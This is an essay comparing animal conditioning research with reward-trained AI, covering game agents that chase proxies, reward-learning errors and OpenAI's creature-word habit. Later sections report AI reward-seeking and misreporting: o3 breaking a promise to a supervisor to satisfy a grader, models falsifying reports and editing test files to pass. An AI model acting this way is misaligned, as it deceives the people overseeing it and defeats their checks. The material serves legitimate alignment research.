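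If dopamine carried a TD error, and both kinds of rat predicted the food equally well, their dopamine responses should look alike. They differ, and *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a recent review, argues from this that dopamine reflects the signal's incentive salience and not just its predictive value. But both models explain the difference using a TD error. In Lesaint and colleagues' model, the error depends on the feature the rat attends to. In Kaveri and Nakahara's, goal-trackers learn slowly from the error. The recordings alone therefore don't show that dopamine carries something other than a TD error.

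The timing of a drug's effect is harder to explain. When Saunders and Robinson injected flupenthixol into the nucleus accumbens core of trained rats, sign-tracking fell and goal-tracking hardly changed. The rats were less engaged from the first trial. Lesaint and colleagues concede that their model cannot reproduce this, because the modeled drug affects only learning, which takes time. Dopamine seems to contribute directly to the signal's attraction, apart from any effect it has on learning.

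A theory called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations) poses a more radical challenge. A TD learner uses a signal to predict how much reward will follow, whereas an ANCCR learner looks back from each reward to the events that came before it and infers which are likely causes. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that, on this theory, dopamine conveys that an event is causally associated with reward, rather than conveying a prediction error.

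ANCCR offers another explanation for the effect of the interval between trials, because its learning rate grows with the time between rewards. With the settings that best fitted the data in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, the learning rate is about 0.012 when rewards are one minute apart and about 0.11 when they are ten minutes apart. In this model, a longer wait would speed up learning about the lever even if the rat never visited an empty tray.

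Work published since 2025 has not settled the matter. Qian and colleagues weakened a learned link between a signal and a reward by giving extra rewards. The link weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when they followed another signal. They took this as evidence for forward-looking learning. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat two signals for the same reward as alike. Every signalled reward would then help preserve the original link, and ANCCR could also explain the result.

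The disagreement extends to the gradual rise in dopamine as an animal approaches a reward. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that this rise depends on the time between trials and presents ANCCR as the simpler explanation. It acknowledges that a TD model could produce the same pattern if shorter intervals weakened discounting, but no known principle implies that they would.

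How much we can learn about reward-trained AI from sign-tracking depends partly on which theory of dopamine is right. If dopamine carries a TD error, a sign-tracking rat is drawn to the lever partly because of a learning rule that engineers also use. If ANCCR or a pure incentive-salience theory is right, the rat and the AI have less in common, and the rat's behaviour is weaker evidence about the AI's.

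The calculation in the table doesn't depend on what dopamine is, because it only describes what a feature learner would do. When the lever appears, going straight to the tray is worth 0.64 and is the best choice. The feature learner values the tray at only 0.21 because it uses one number both for a tray about to receive food and for a tray that will stay empty for another minute. An ordinary learner values these situations separately, so it goes to the tray. The feature learner goes to the lever, even though it learned from the same pellets and had no built-in attraction to levers. For Flagel and colleagues' rats, this mistake only means a short detour, but on an omission schedule the same behavior can make an animal lose its food.

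## Game-playing agents that pursue what went with reward

Deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, can produce a mistake that looks much like the feature learner's. Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations, using simple video games.

### The coin and the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They trained the agent with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, so it had to learn skills that also work in new levels. Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to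 the end of the level.

The coin still had a little influence on the agent. An agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one by chance, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such an agent would miss the coin by treating the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than this estimate.

They also trained agents on mixtures of levels, with the coin placed at random in some of them. When just 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents pursued the coin much more reliably in the test, and raising that percentage helped further. Running past the coin in those levels delays or forfeits the reward, which is apparently enough to make agents favour the coin over the right-hand end.

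In a second game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. Performance in the test improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, so an agent can keep relying on a proxy that is only roughly accurate.

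### What the critic valued

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic separately from its actor. They showed the critic 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. It predicted much higher reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction peaked just before the agent passed through the wall, but the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. If the actor had been seeking what the critic valued, it should have stopped there or turned back. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic, trained on the same levels, had learned to value the wall.

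The CoinRun critic resembles the feature learner, since it gives a high value to something that only accompanied the reward. But a sign-tracking rat stays with the lever, and an agent drawn to predicted reward in the same way would have stayed at the wall. The critic shaped the actor during training but had no part in choosing the actor's moves afterwards.

### Keys that open chests

The agent's behavior in a third game is closer to what happens in animals. The agent moves through a maze of keys and chests, where each key opens one chest and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The game displays the keys the agent already holds in the top right corner,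 and sometimes the agent headed for these and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them while chests remained unopened.

In training, every key was useful because it could open another chest, as in a maze with three keys and six chests. In a maze with six keys and three chests, the last three keys the agent collects are worth nothing. A learner that stores a single value for picking up a key will overvalue those three, much as the feature learner undervalues the tray by using one number for two situations.

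Conditioned reinforcement could produce such a value. Once keys predict chests, picking one up gives a positive TD error, so training strengthens key-collecting before any chest opens. Rats that poke their noses into a hole just to see the lever are similarly working for a signal of reward. The wall in CoinRun is different because reaching it was not a step towards the coin. The agent reached both at about the same moment, and then the episode ended. Training may have strengthened moving right because it brought the coin closer, but a direction of travel is not a signal that an agent can collect.

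Langosco and colleagues suggest, more simply, that the agent behaved this way because keys came more often than rewards and so were easier to learn from. They did not report how the critic valued a key. A stricter test would copy the experiments in which animals press a lever to light a lamp that once came before food. One could put the trained agent in a maze with no chests, give it a switch that produces keys, let it keep learning, and see whether it learns to use the switch.

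| | Coin agent | Key agent | Animal on an omission schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went with reward | The right-hand end of the level | Keys, which the agent needed | A light or a lever |
| Effect of pursuing it during training | Led to the coin | Led to more chests | Cancelled the food |
| Learning during the test | None | None | Continued throughout |
| Form of the response | Whatever moves the level required | Whatever moves the maze required | Mostly pecking, biting or sniffing |

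In every column, something correlated with reward controls behaviour, but the other rows limit what we can conclude from that. After training, Langosco and colleagues froze the agents' weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. The agents also had no memory of earlier moments, so missing a hundred coins could not help an agent reach the next one. A pigeon that loses its grain by pecking has hundreds more trials to learn from. The coin agent's persistence therefore does not show how well such an attachment would resist correction.

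### Following the wrong partner

Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the system is still capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count a system as capable if a little further training or a suitable prompt would get it to perform the task well.

In their clearest example, an agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner too, kept losing reward, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

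This agent looks more like the pigeon on an omission schedule, because it is now penalized for following its partner. The network received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following. But the penalties did not change its weights, and the partner had always been a reliable guide in training. The agent had also been trained to predict the partner's position, which may have made the partner especially easy to follow.

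Another of their agents never stopped learning. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As it got better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees in most of the 256 copies of its world, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to spare trees when they were scarce, and the trees and the reward recovered. The Brelands described no such recovery in their pigs. One simulated agent is limited evidence for a comparison with the pigs, but it behaved as one would expect of a learner that still receives corrections.

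### Predicting which feature will win

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account cannot predict whether training will produce the intended goal or a proxy, since both fit the training data. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this from an agent's training history. Their 298 agents each learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Some agents had a single goal, and others trained on one goal and then another. Some mazes also contained a second object that earned no reward. After training, they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

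The agents' choices were fairly consistent, though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. These scores identified the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs that showed a clear preference.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Which feature an agent pursues evidently depends on details of the images and the network that studies of pigeons are unlikely to reveal.

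The agents trained on two goals in succession make a more interesting comparison with conditioning. They stayed attracted to features of the first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents became even more attracted to it and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until their sum reaches a target. As a simplified example, suppose that all feature values start at 0 and are learned at the same rate, and that the target is 1.

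| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When training on the red cross begins, red already supplies half of the target. Red and cross share the other half, so the cross ends up with 0.25 instead of 0.5. The diamond keeps its value because it no longer appears. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the same numbers if the features are signals and the reward is 1. This is a partial form of blocking, and Brown and Young point out the resemblance.

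The full model lets features differ in how quickly the agent learns about them, and lets training on one feature affect another. It predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of clear cases, or 79 per cent excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its error hardly rose when it was tested on agents left out of the fitting. A version that used only the last goal was right in 77.3 per cent of clear cases, so earlier training clearly matters. A version that ignored the order of training scored 87.1 per cent, so the order matters less.

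The lasting attraction of the first goal is weaker evidence of attachment than it may seem. For the agents without a second object, the first goal was absent during the second stage. They therefore had no chance to reach it and get no reward, as a rat does in extinction, or to lose anything by approaching it, as a rat does under omission. In Brown and Young's model, training with a worthless object in view tends to lower the value of that object's features. The experiments also used only one kind of network, one training method and one run for each training history.

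### Means that pay like ends

An agent may also keep pursuing a step on the way to its goal because its designers mistakenly rewarded that step. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small amount of such reward can ruin an agent's behaviour.

Their example has three situations: a common state worth 0, a means worth −1 and an end worth *M*, a large number. In the common state, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability *ε* at each step and reaches the means. From there it can stay or go on to the end, which sends it back to the common state. The best policy is always to move on. The agent then spends its time in the three states in the proportions 1 : *ε* : *ε*, and its average reward per step is

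*ε*(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2*ε*)

Suppose *M* is 20 and the designers' reward is correct except that it gives the means 1 instead of −1. Under the designers' reward, an agent that always moves on averages 21*ε*/(1 + 2*ε*) per step, while an agent that stays at the means gets 1. Staying earns more reward whenever *ε* is below 1/19.

| Chance of leaving the common state (*ε*) | Moving on: designers' reward | Staying at the means: designers' reward | Moving on: true reward | Staying at the means: true reward |
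|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.58 | −1 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.86 | −1 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.19 | −1 |

In the lower two rows, an agent that perfectly maximises the designers' reward chooses the worst possible policy, because it can easily stay at the means indefinitely but would struggle to return to the end.

Such an error can arise when developers learn the reward from people's choices. A person who compares two short clips of behaviour will often prefer the one that leads towards a good outcome, even if nothing good has happened yet. The usual method treats the choice as a report of reward already received. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the method recovers the value of each state instead of its reward. With longer clips, it recovers a mixture of the two. In their example, even a small share of value traps the agent if *M*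 is large and *ε* is small. For *ε* = 0.05, the faulty reward in the table is about 89 per cent reward and 11 per cent value.

Marklund and colleagues also cite an agent that Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained on a learned reward in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They do not claim that their theorem covers such games, where reward and value mix less neatly.

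An agent stuck on a ladder is hacking its reward, unlike an animal on an omission schedule, though it resembles a rat gnawing a lever. The TD rule shows the difference. Suppose a signal has a value of 0.875 but gives no reward itself, and the learner stays beside it. Without discounting, the error is 0 + 0.875 − 0.875 = 0, so the learner gains nothing by staying. If a designer mistakenly gives 0.875 as reward for every step spent there, the learner gains each time it stays. TD learning keeps a signal's value separate from reward, and the designer's mistake removes that separation.

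### Does reward become the goal?

In the policy-gradient update, reward only sets the size and direction of a change to the network's weights. The network does not have to detect or represent reward. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to maximise reward, which Turner (2022) argues, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, misrepresents what reward does to a network.

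Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it. Later the robot may work out that the button causes these updates. But training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would press it. On this view, a trained agent will mostly pursue things that went with reward in the past, and will not reliably choose reward when it must choose between reward and the task.

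Turner originally argued that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, but in November 2022 added a correction to the essay withdrawing this as a general claim about policy gradients. The update changes whichever weights would make the action more likely, and those need not be the ones that produced it. An agent that jumped only because its choices are partly random may have had no tendency to jump for the reward to strengthen. Turner now claims that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A note from September 2023 restricts this to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

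The restriction excludes programs that search ahead for the actions with the highest predicted reward. These programs do aim at reward, and critics expect capable agents to plan in some such way. Critics also argue that training favours whatever earns the most reward, and so should favour agents that seek reward for its own sake. Turner replies that training equally favours agents that seek anything always found with reward. If the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects will do just as well. This reply is weaker when training covers many tasks that have little in common except reward, and Turner accepts that such training may strengthen thoughts about reward. Language models are a further difficulty because they learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it.

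The game-playing agents mostly behave as Turner would expect. The agent that followed the wrong partner is the strongest example, because it received its past rewards as an input and still did nothing to increase its reward. The pigeons on the omission schedule fit Turner's conclusion but not the mechanism behind it. If reward only strengthened the behaviour that came before it, the pigeons would have learned not to peck.

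### What the animals add

Ambiguous training data can explain the coin agent's behavior without the animal findings. Seeking the coin and running to the right earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent could learn either, and running to the right was probably easier. The animal findings would be useful here only if they predicted something that the ambiguity does not.

Conditioning research does make one such prediction, about competition between features. If an agent learns to reach a red diamond and is then trained to reach a red cross, it could learn to seek either red things or crosses. That ambiguity alone gives no reason to expect the earlier training to affect which it learns. Blocking, in which earlier learning about one cue reduces learning about another cue presented with it, does give a reason, and Brown and Young's agents show the effect. But blocking is a different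 phenomenon from sign-tracking or instinctive drift, and machine-learning researchers had already found that features a network learns easily can suppress its learning about others.

The distinctive prediction from sign-tracking is that a learner can keep pursuing a cue despite clear evidence against doing so. An omission schedule provides such evidence, because every peck at the key loses the grain. If ambiguity fully explains the behavior of the game-playing agents, they should give up a proxy once training includes enough cases in which it fails. Including a few levels with randomly placed coins improved the agents' behavior, which supports this explanation. But those levels were part of training from the start, so the result does not show whether an agent would abandon a proxy it had already learned.

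To find out, one could keep training the finished coin agent in levels where the coin lies somewhere along the way and touching the end wall removes it (omission). A second copy of the agent would train in levels with no coin (extinction). Townsend and Smith's rats stayed interested in the lever under omission and largely abandoned it under extinction. An ordinary policy-gradient agent should show the opposite pattern. Under omission, stopping for the coin earns more reward than running past it, so each update should weaken the tendency to run to the wall. Under extinction, every action earns the same reward, so the updates should change the agent's behavior little. If the agent instead kept running to the wall longer under omission than under extinction, ambiguous training data could not explain the result.

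## Language models that keep habits linked to reward

From late 2025, OpenAI's language models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of this habit to a reward the company had introduced for another purpose.

A habit like this could have several causes. The creature words might have gained value as signals of reward, as a lever does for a sign-tracking rat. Training might have made the words more likely in general, without their becoming signals of reward. Or the models might have worked out what was rewarded and produced it deliberately. The circumstances in which the words appeared help distinguish these explanations.

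### The goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. This did not seem alarming at the time. The rise after GPT-5.4 was bigger, and OpenAI's staff noticed that the words were especially common when users had selected a personality called Nerdy, which added an instruction to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

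The instruction explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared answers its models had written during reward training, setting those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" against other answers to the same tasks. A reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. Yet as training increased creature words in answers with the instruction, it increased them by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. The habit could spread this way and still be concentrated in answers with the instruction, because the two rates could start far apart. If training tripled both, for instance, one might go from 3 in 100 answers to 9 in 100, and the other from 3 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000.

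Retraining on the models' own answers probably helped the habit grow. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to reproduce example answers, and some of OpenAI's examples came from its own models. As creature words became more common in those models' answers, they also became more common in the examples, making the next model more likely to use them. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often.

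OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of creatures fell. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

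### A faulty reward and a habit that spread

The habit began with a faulty reward. OpenAI wanted a playful style, but its reward signal also favoured creature words, much as a reward model can favour long answers when developers want good ones. The coin agent, by contrast, learned to run to the right even though its reward was correct.

The spread of words such as "goblin" to other conversations looks more like proxy attachment, since the Nerdy reward did not apply there. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that using these words reduced the models' reward in those conversations, whereas a pigeon on an omission schedule loses grain with every peck.

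GPT-5.5 also does not show that the habit can survive without support, because its fine-tuning data contained the words and gave it fresh examples to imitate. The drop in the words' use in GPT-5.4 Thinking is equally hard to interpret. Withdrawing Nerdy removed the instruction that brought out the words most strongly, so the model may have used them less without unlearning the habit.

A general habit is the simplest explanation. A policy-gradient update changes weights that the network uses for many prompts, so it can make a word more likely on many prompts besides those that earned the reward. If the updates raised the odds of "goblin" by a similar factor across prompts, and the word remained rare, the two rates would rise by about the same proportion, as OpenAI observed.

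The other explanations fit less well. If the Nerdy instruction had worked like a lit key, the model's use of the words should have increased mainly when the instruction was present. A model deliberately pursuing the Nerdy reward would also have had little reason to use them without that instruction.

A reward signal may need only a slight bias to pass on a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which two judges with different preferences score the same answers. If *c* is the mean of their scores and *s* is half the difference between them, the reward is

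*r* = *c* + *αs*

This equals one judge's score when *α* is 1, and only the part that the judges share when *α* is 0. In the two set-ups examined this way, the model took on the judge's trait when *α* was 1 but not when it was 0, even though *s* made up only a few per cent of the variation in reward. Replacing the eight scores in each group with their ranks made no detectable difference, so the order of the answers was enough to pass on the trait.

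The effect can also be fragile. In one case it disappeared when the experimenters reworded the sentence that gave the judge its preference.

### Rewarding one behaviour and changing others

Reward can also change behaviour that is not obviously connected to the training task. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (2025), Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximise its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. The model learned to exploit a cooperative opponent by defecting.

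Jiao and colleagues then gave the model three other tests of social preferences. One was the Dictator Game, in which a player divides money with someone who has no say. Another measured how the model weighed its own gains against other people's, and the third was a questionnaire about narcissism. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than it had been before training.

A cue with learned value could explain the model's choices in the Dictator Game, because larger payoffs for the model went with reward during training and the game offers such payoffs too. A model that had learned to maximise its score in games might also choose larger payoffs deliberately. Neither explanation extends easily to a questionnaire that offers no payoff, so a more general change in the model's behaviour seems more likely.

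Any further training might have shifted the model's answers, so comparing it with its earlier self doesn't establish that the selfish reward caused the change. A better comparison would be with a twin, a second copy that received the same rewards whatever it did. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses this design to study how control over reward affects later learning. One copy usually gets a reward for a particular answer, and its twin gets the same rewards in the same order. Chang and Smith paired their rats in a similar way. If a twin of Jiao and colleagues' model also became more selfish, rewarding defection could not be the cause.

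Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, give an idea of how large such side effects are. In three models, they tried to strengthen one trait at a time, such as cooperation, power-seeking or concern for the user, and measured the effect on 23 others. They used several methods, including GRPO with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. Across all methods, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the intended one.

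Some side effects were unwelcome. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples of cooperation, all three became more willing to help with harmful requests. Part of the change had little to do with the chosen trait, since in one model, fine-tuning on deliberately neutral examples produced trait shifts about half the size of a typical side effect. This supports the worry about Jiao and colleagues' comparison, though the neutral training used examples rather than reward.

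Reward and imitation also changed different traits. The side effects of GRPO correlated only moderately (0.42) with those of fine-tuning on examples. Each method's side effects were more similar across models, with correlations of 0.63 for GRPO and 0.71 for fine-tuning. Both kinds of training were involved in OpenAI's creature words, and each may have spread them to different conversations. But Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, and their examples of one trait inevitably contained hints of others.

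Beneficial traits can spread too. OpenAI reports that rewarding them in realistic scenarios improved its models' behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered.

### Making a model choose between its grader and its users

A model could also behave well only because it expects a grader, the automated process that scores its answers, to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, this model acts just like one that follows their intentions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research developed a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

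Describing a grader's preference in a prompt sometimes leads a model to follow it over the user's request. When researchers asked one version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained a stray block of text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, it returned 4. But models can recognise such a conflict as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users because it reasoned that the real graders would reward that.

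Højmark and colleagues therefore taught models the information through further training on thousands of invented news articles, style guides, meeting transcripts and other documents, all set in a world where the grader has a particular preference. For example, the grader might reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer longer "for-loops". A second copy of the model was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. None of the documents described an AI acting on the preferences, since that would have given the models an example to imitate.

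The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate(grader prefers *f*, users prefer the opposite) − rate(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer *f*)

Here *f* is a feature such as list comprehensions, and each rate is the share of programs that contain it. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of 0, and one that followed its users' preference would have a negative gap. In other versions, the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

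The experiment needs a rival because a model can follow one party's preference without trying to please that party. In an early version without a rival, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and began to use comprehensions.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always favoured the party the copy had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had already leaned that way, and this copy's training had been the least successful of the three.

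The main test used four versions of o3, saved at different points during reward training for capabilities and before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version to cover three features of coding style, every pair of parties and both directions of preference. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as reward training went on, while gaps between the other parties changed little. The growth was clear on short programming tasks, but results on longer exercises were mixed.

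They also tested honesty, using invented documents that described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its work. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time in the same two cases.

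The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so almost all of the large gap came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the gap was again small in the early version and large in the late version.

Højmark and colleagues then measured two models that Redwood Research had trained with reward on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by changing the files that tested their programs. The table compares these two models' gaps with those of the original models, and includes the promise test for o3.

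| Model | Behaviour measured | Gap early in, or before, the reward training | Gap after more reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Breaking a promise to finish a task | 16 points | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | Using list comprehensions | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Using list comprehensions | 2 points | 15 points |

*All gaps are in the grader's favour. Those for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 are averages over the grader's three rivals.*

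*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, points out that a model can cheat from a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader. But a habit of altering test files would not make a model switch between comprehensions and for-loops to suit the grader. The larger gaps suggest that these models had learned something more general.

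The evidence for growth during ordinary reward training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short tasks. Training on invented documents might also change a model in unintended ways. A small gap would be hard to interpret, because the model might have failed to recall the documents during the task.

### How far this resembles an omission schedule

Like an omission schedule, Højmark and colleagues' method puts two influences on behaviour in conflict, in this case the grader's preferences and those of users or developers. These two sets of preferences usually agree.

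The two failures are nearly opposite, however. The pigeon loses its grain by pecking at a signal of reward, whereas the reward-seeking model disregards what users or developers want in order to do what it believes will earn reward. The model also receives no reward or penalty during the test, so the result doesn't show whether its behaviour would persist after correction.

A closer parallel is the test for habit in which a rat eats its fill of pellets before it can press a lever. A goal-directed rat then stops pressing. The late version of o3 behaved like that rat, because it adjusted after training on documents alone, without being rewarded for either choice. Its two copies had the same reward history, so neither a habit of breaking promises nor a learned value for breaking them can explain why they behaved so differently.

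The model could still have learned a more general value. If satisfying the grader earned reward across many tasks, the grader's preferences might have become attractive in themselves, much like a conditioned reinforcer. Højmark and colleagues' definition is meant to cover both a model that treats the grader's approval as an end and one that uses it to achieve something else. Also training the model on documents saying that nobody will grade certain tasks might help separate learned attraction from calculation. On those tasks, a model that works out what will earn reward should ignore the grader's preferences, while a model attracted to the preferences themselves should still follow them.

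Some of the models' written reasoning suggests calculation. In one transcript, the late version of o3 recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader would fail an unfinished task, and decided to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues chose this example as an illustration. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts.

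Studies of models' internal activity also offer some support. Anthropic examined a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and found that a feature related to reinforcement learning was active when it did so. This finding is only a correlation, and it comes from a model trained to show the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

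Turner's argument that trained agents will mostly not pursue reward is weakest for systems trained on very varied tasks and on text about reward, and the versions of o3 were trained on both. Pigeons and game-playing agents cannot learn from text how their rewards work, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a model will do with that information.

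## Whether language models revert to what they learned first

A language model learns a great deal from text before reward training begins. If that earlier learning later displaced the rewarded behaviour, the model would resemble the Brelands' pigs, which carried coins well for weeks and then went back to rooting. For the comparison to hold, something in the model must function as instinct did in the pigs, and it must override the rewarded behaviour while the reward is still available.

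### What could play the part of instinct

Animals have fixed, instinctive responses that predicted food triggers and that reward does not easily erase. A program could have a similar response built into its design, like the built-in push in Shan and colleagues' simulated agents. Ordinary language models don't, because although their architecture is fixed, nearly all their behaviour comes from weights that training can change. Developers can add a filter that replaces a model's answer when a classifier rates it dangerous. The filter's response is also fixed, but it depends on predicted danger rather than predicted reward.

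According to an essay in Asterisk, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and can do little useful at birth. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and handles both innate reflexes and the rewards that train the rest of the brain. It cannot represent learned concepts, so Byrnes proposes that other circuits learn to predict what it is about to do. These circuits would connect learned patterns to innate responses. On this account, a circuit that had learned to predict feeding from the sight of a wooden coin could help the coin trigger rooting.

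The essay cites a finding that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put most of its species-specific detail there. But the essay describes the theory's details as far from validated.

In language model training, the grader is the closest thing to the steering subsystem, but it sits outside the model and cannot trigger an answer directly. The model therefore gets the rewards without the reflexes that made the pigs lose their food. Byrnes expects researchers eventually to build general AI with both subsystems, and such a system could also have reflexes if its designers included them.

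Pretraining is the possible counterpart to instinct that experiments can test now. It gives the model many ready-made ways of writing, and its effects can last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding text in which AI systems behave well improved models' behaviour, and that the improvement lasted through later training. But pretrained behaviour differs from instinct because the model stores it in the same weights that reward training later changes, and because nothing in pretraining links it to a prediction of reward.

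A model might revert to earlier behaviour while the same reward continues, as the pigs did. It might also revert after the reward has stopped or after further training has favoured other behaviour. Only the first case would correspond to instinctive drift.

### Why early habits lead at first

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reward training affects what it learns later, published a toy model of the first situation in 2026. A program chooses among a few actions. Each action *i* has a score *θ*ᵢ, and its probability *π*ᵢ is proportional to e^(*θ*ᵢ). At each update, the score changes by

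Δ*θ*ᵢ = *η* *π*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the action's reward and *r̄* is the average reward at the current probabilities, so the term in brackets is the action's advantage. The formula is the policy-gradient update averaged over many samples. The factor *π*ᵢ appears because the program learns about an action only by taking it.

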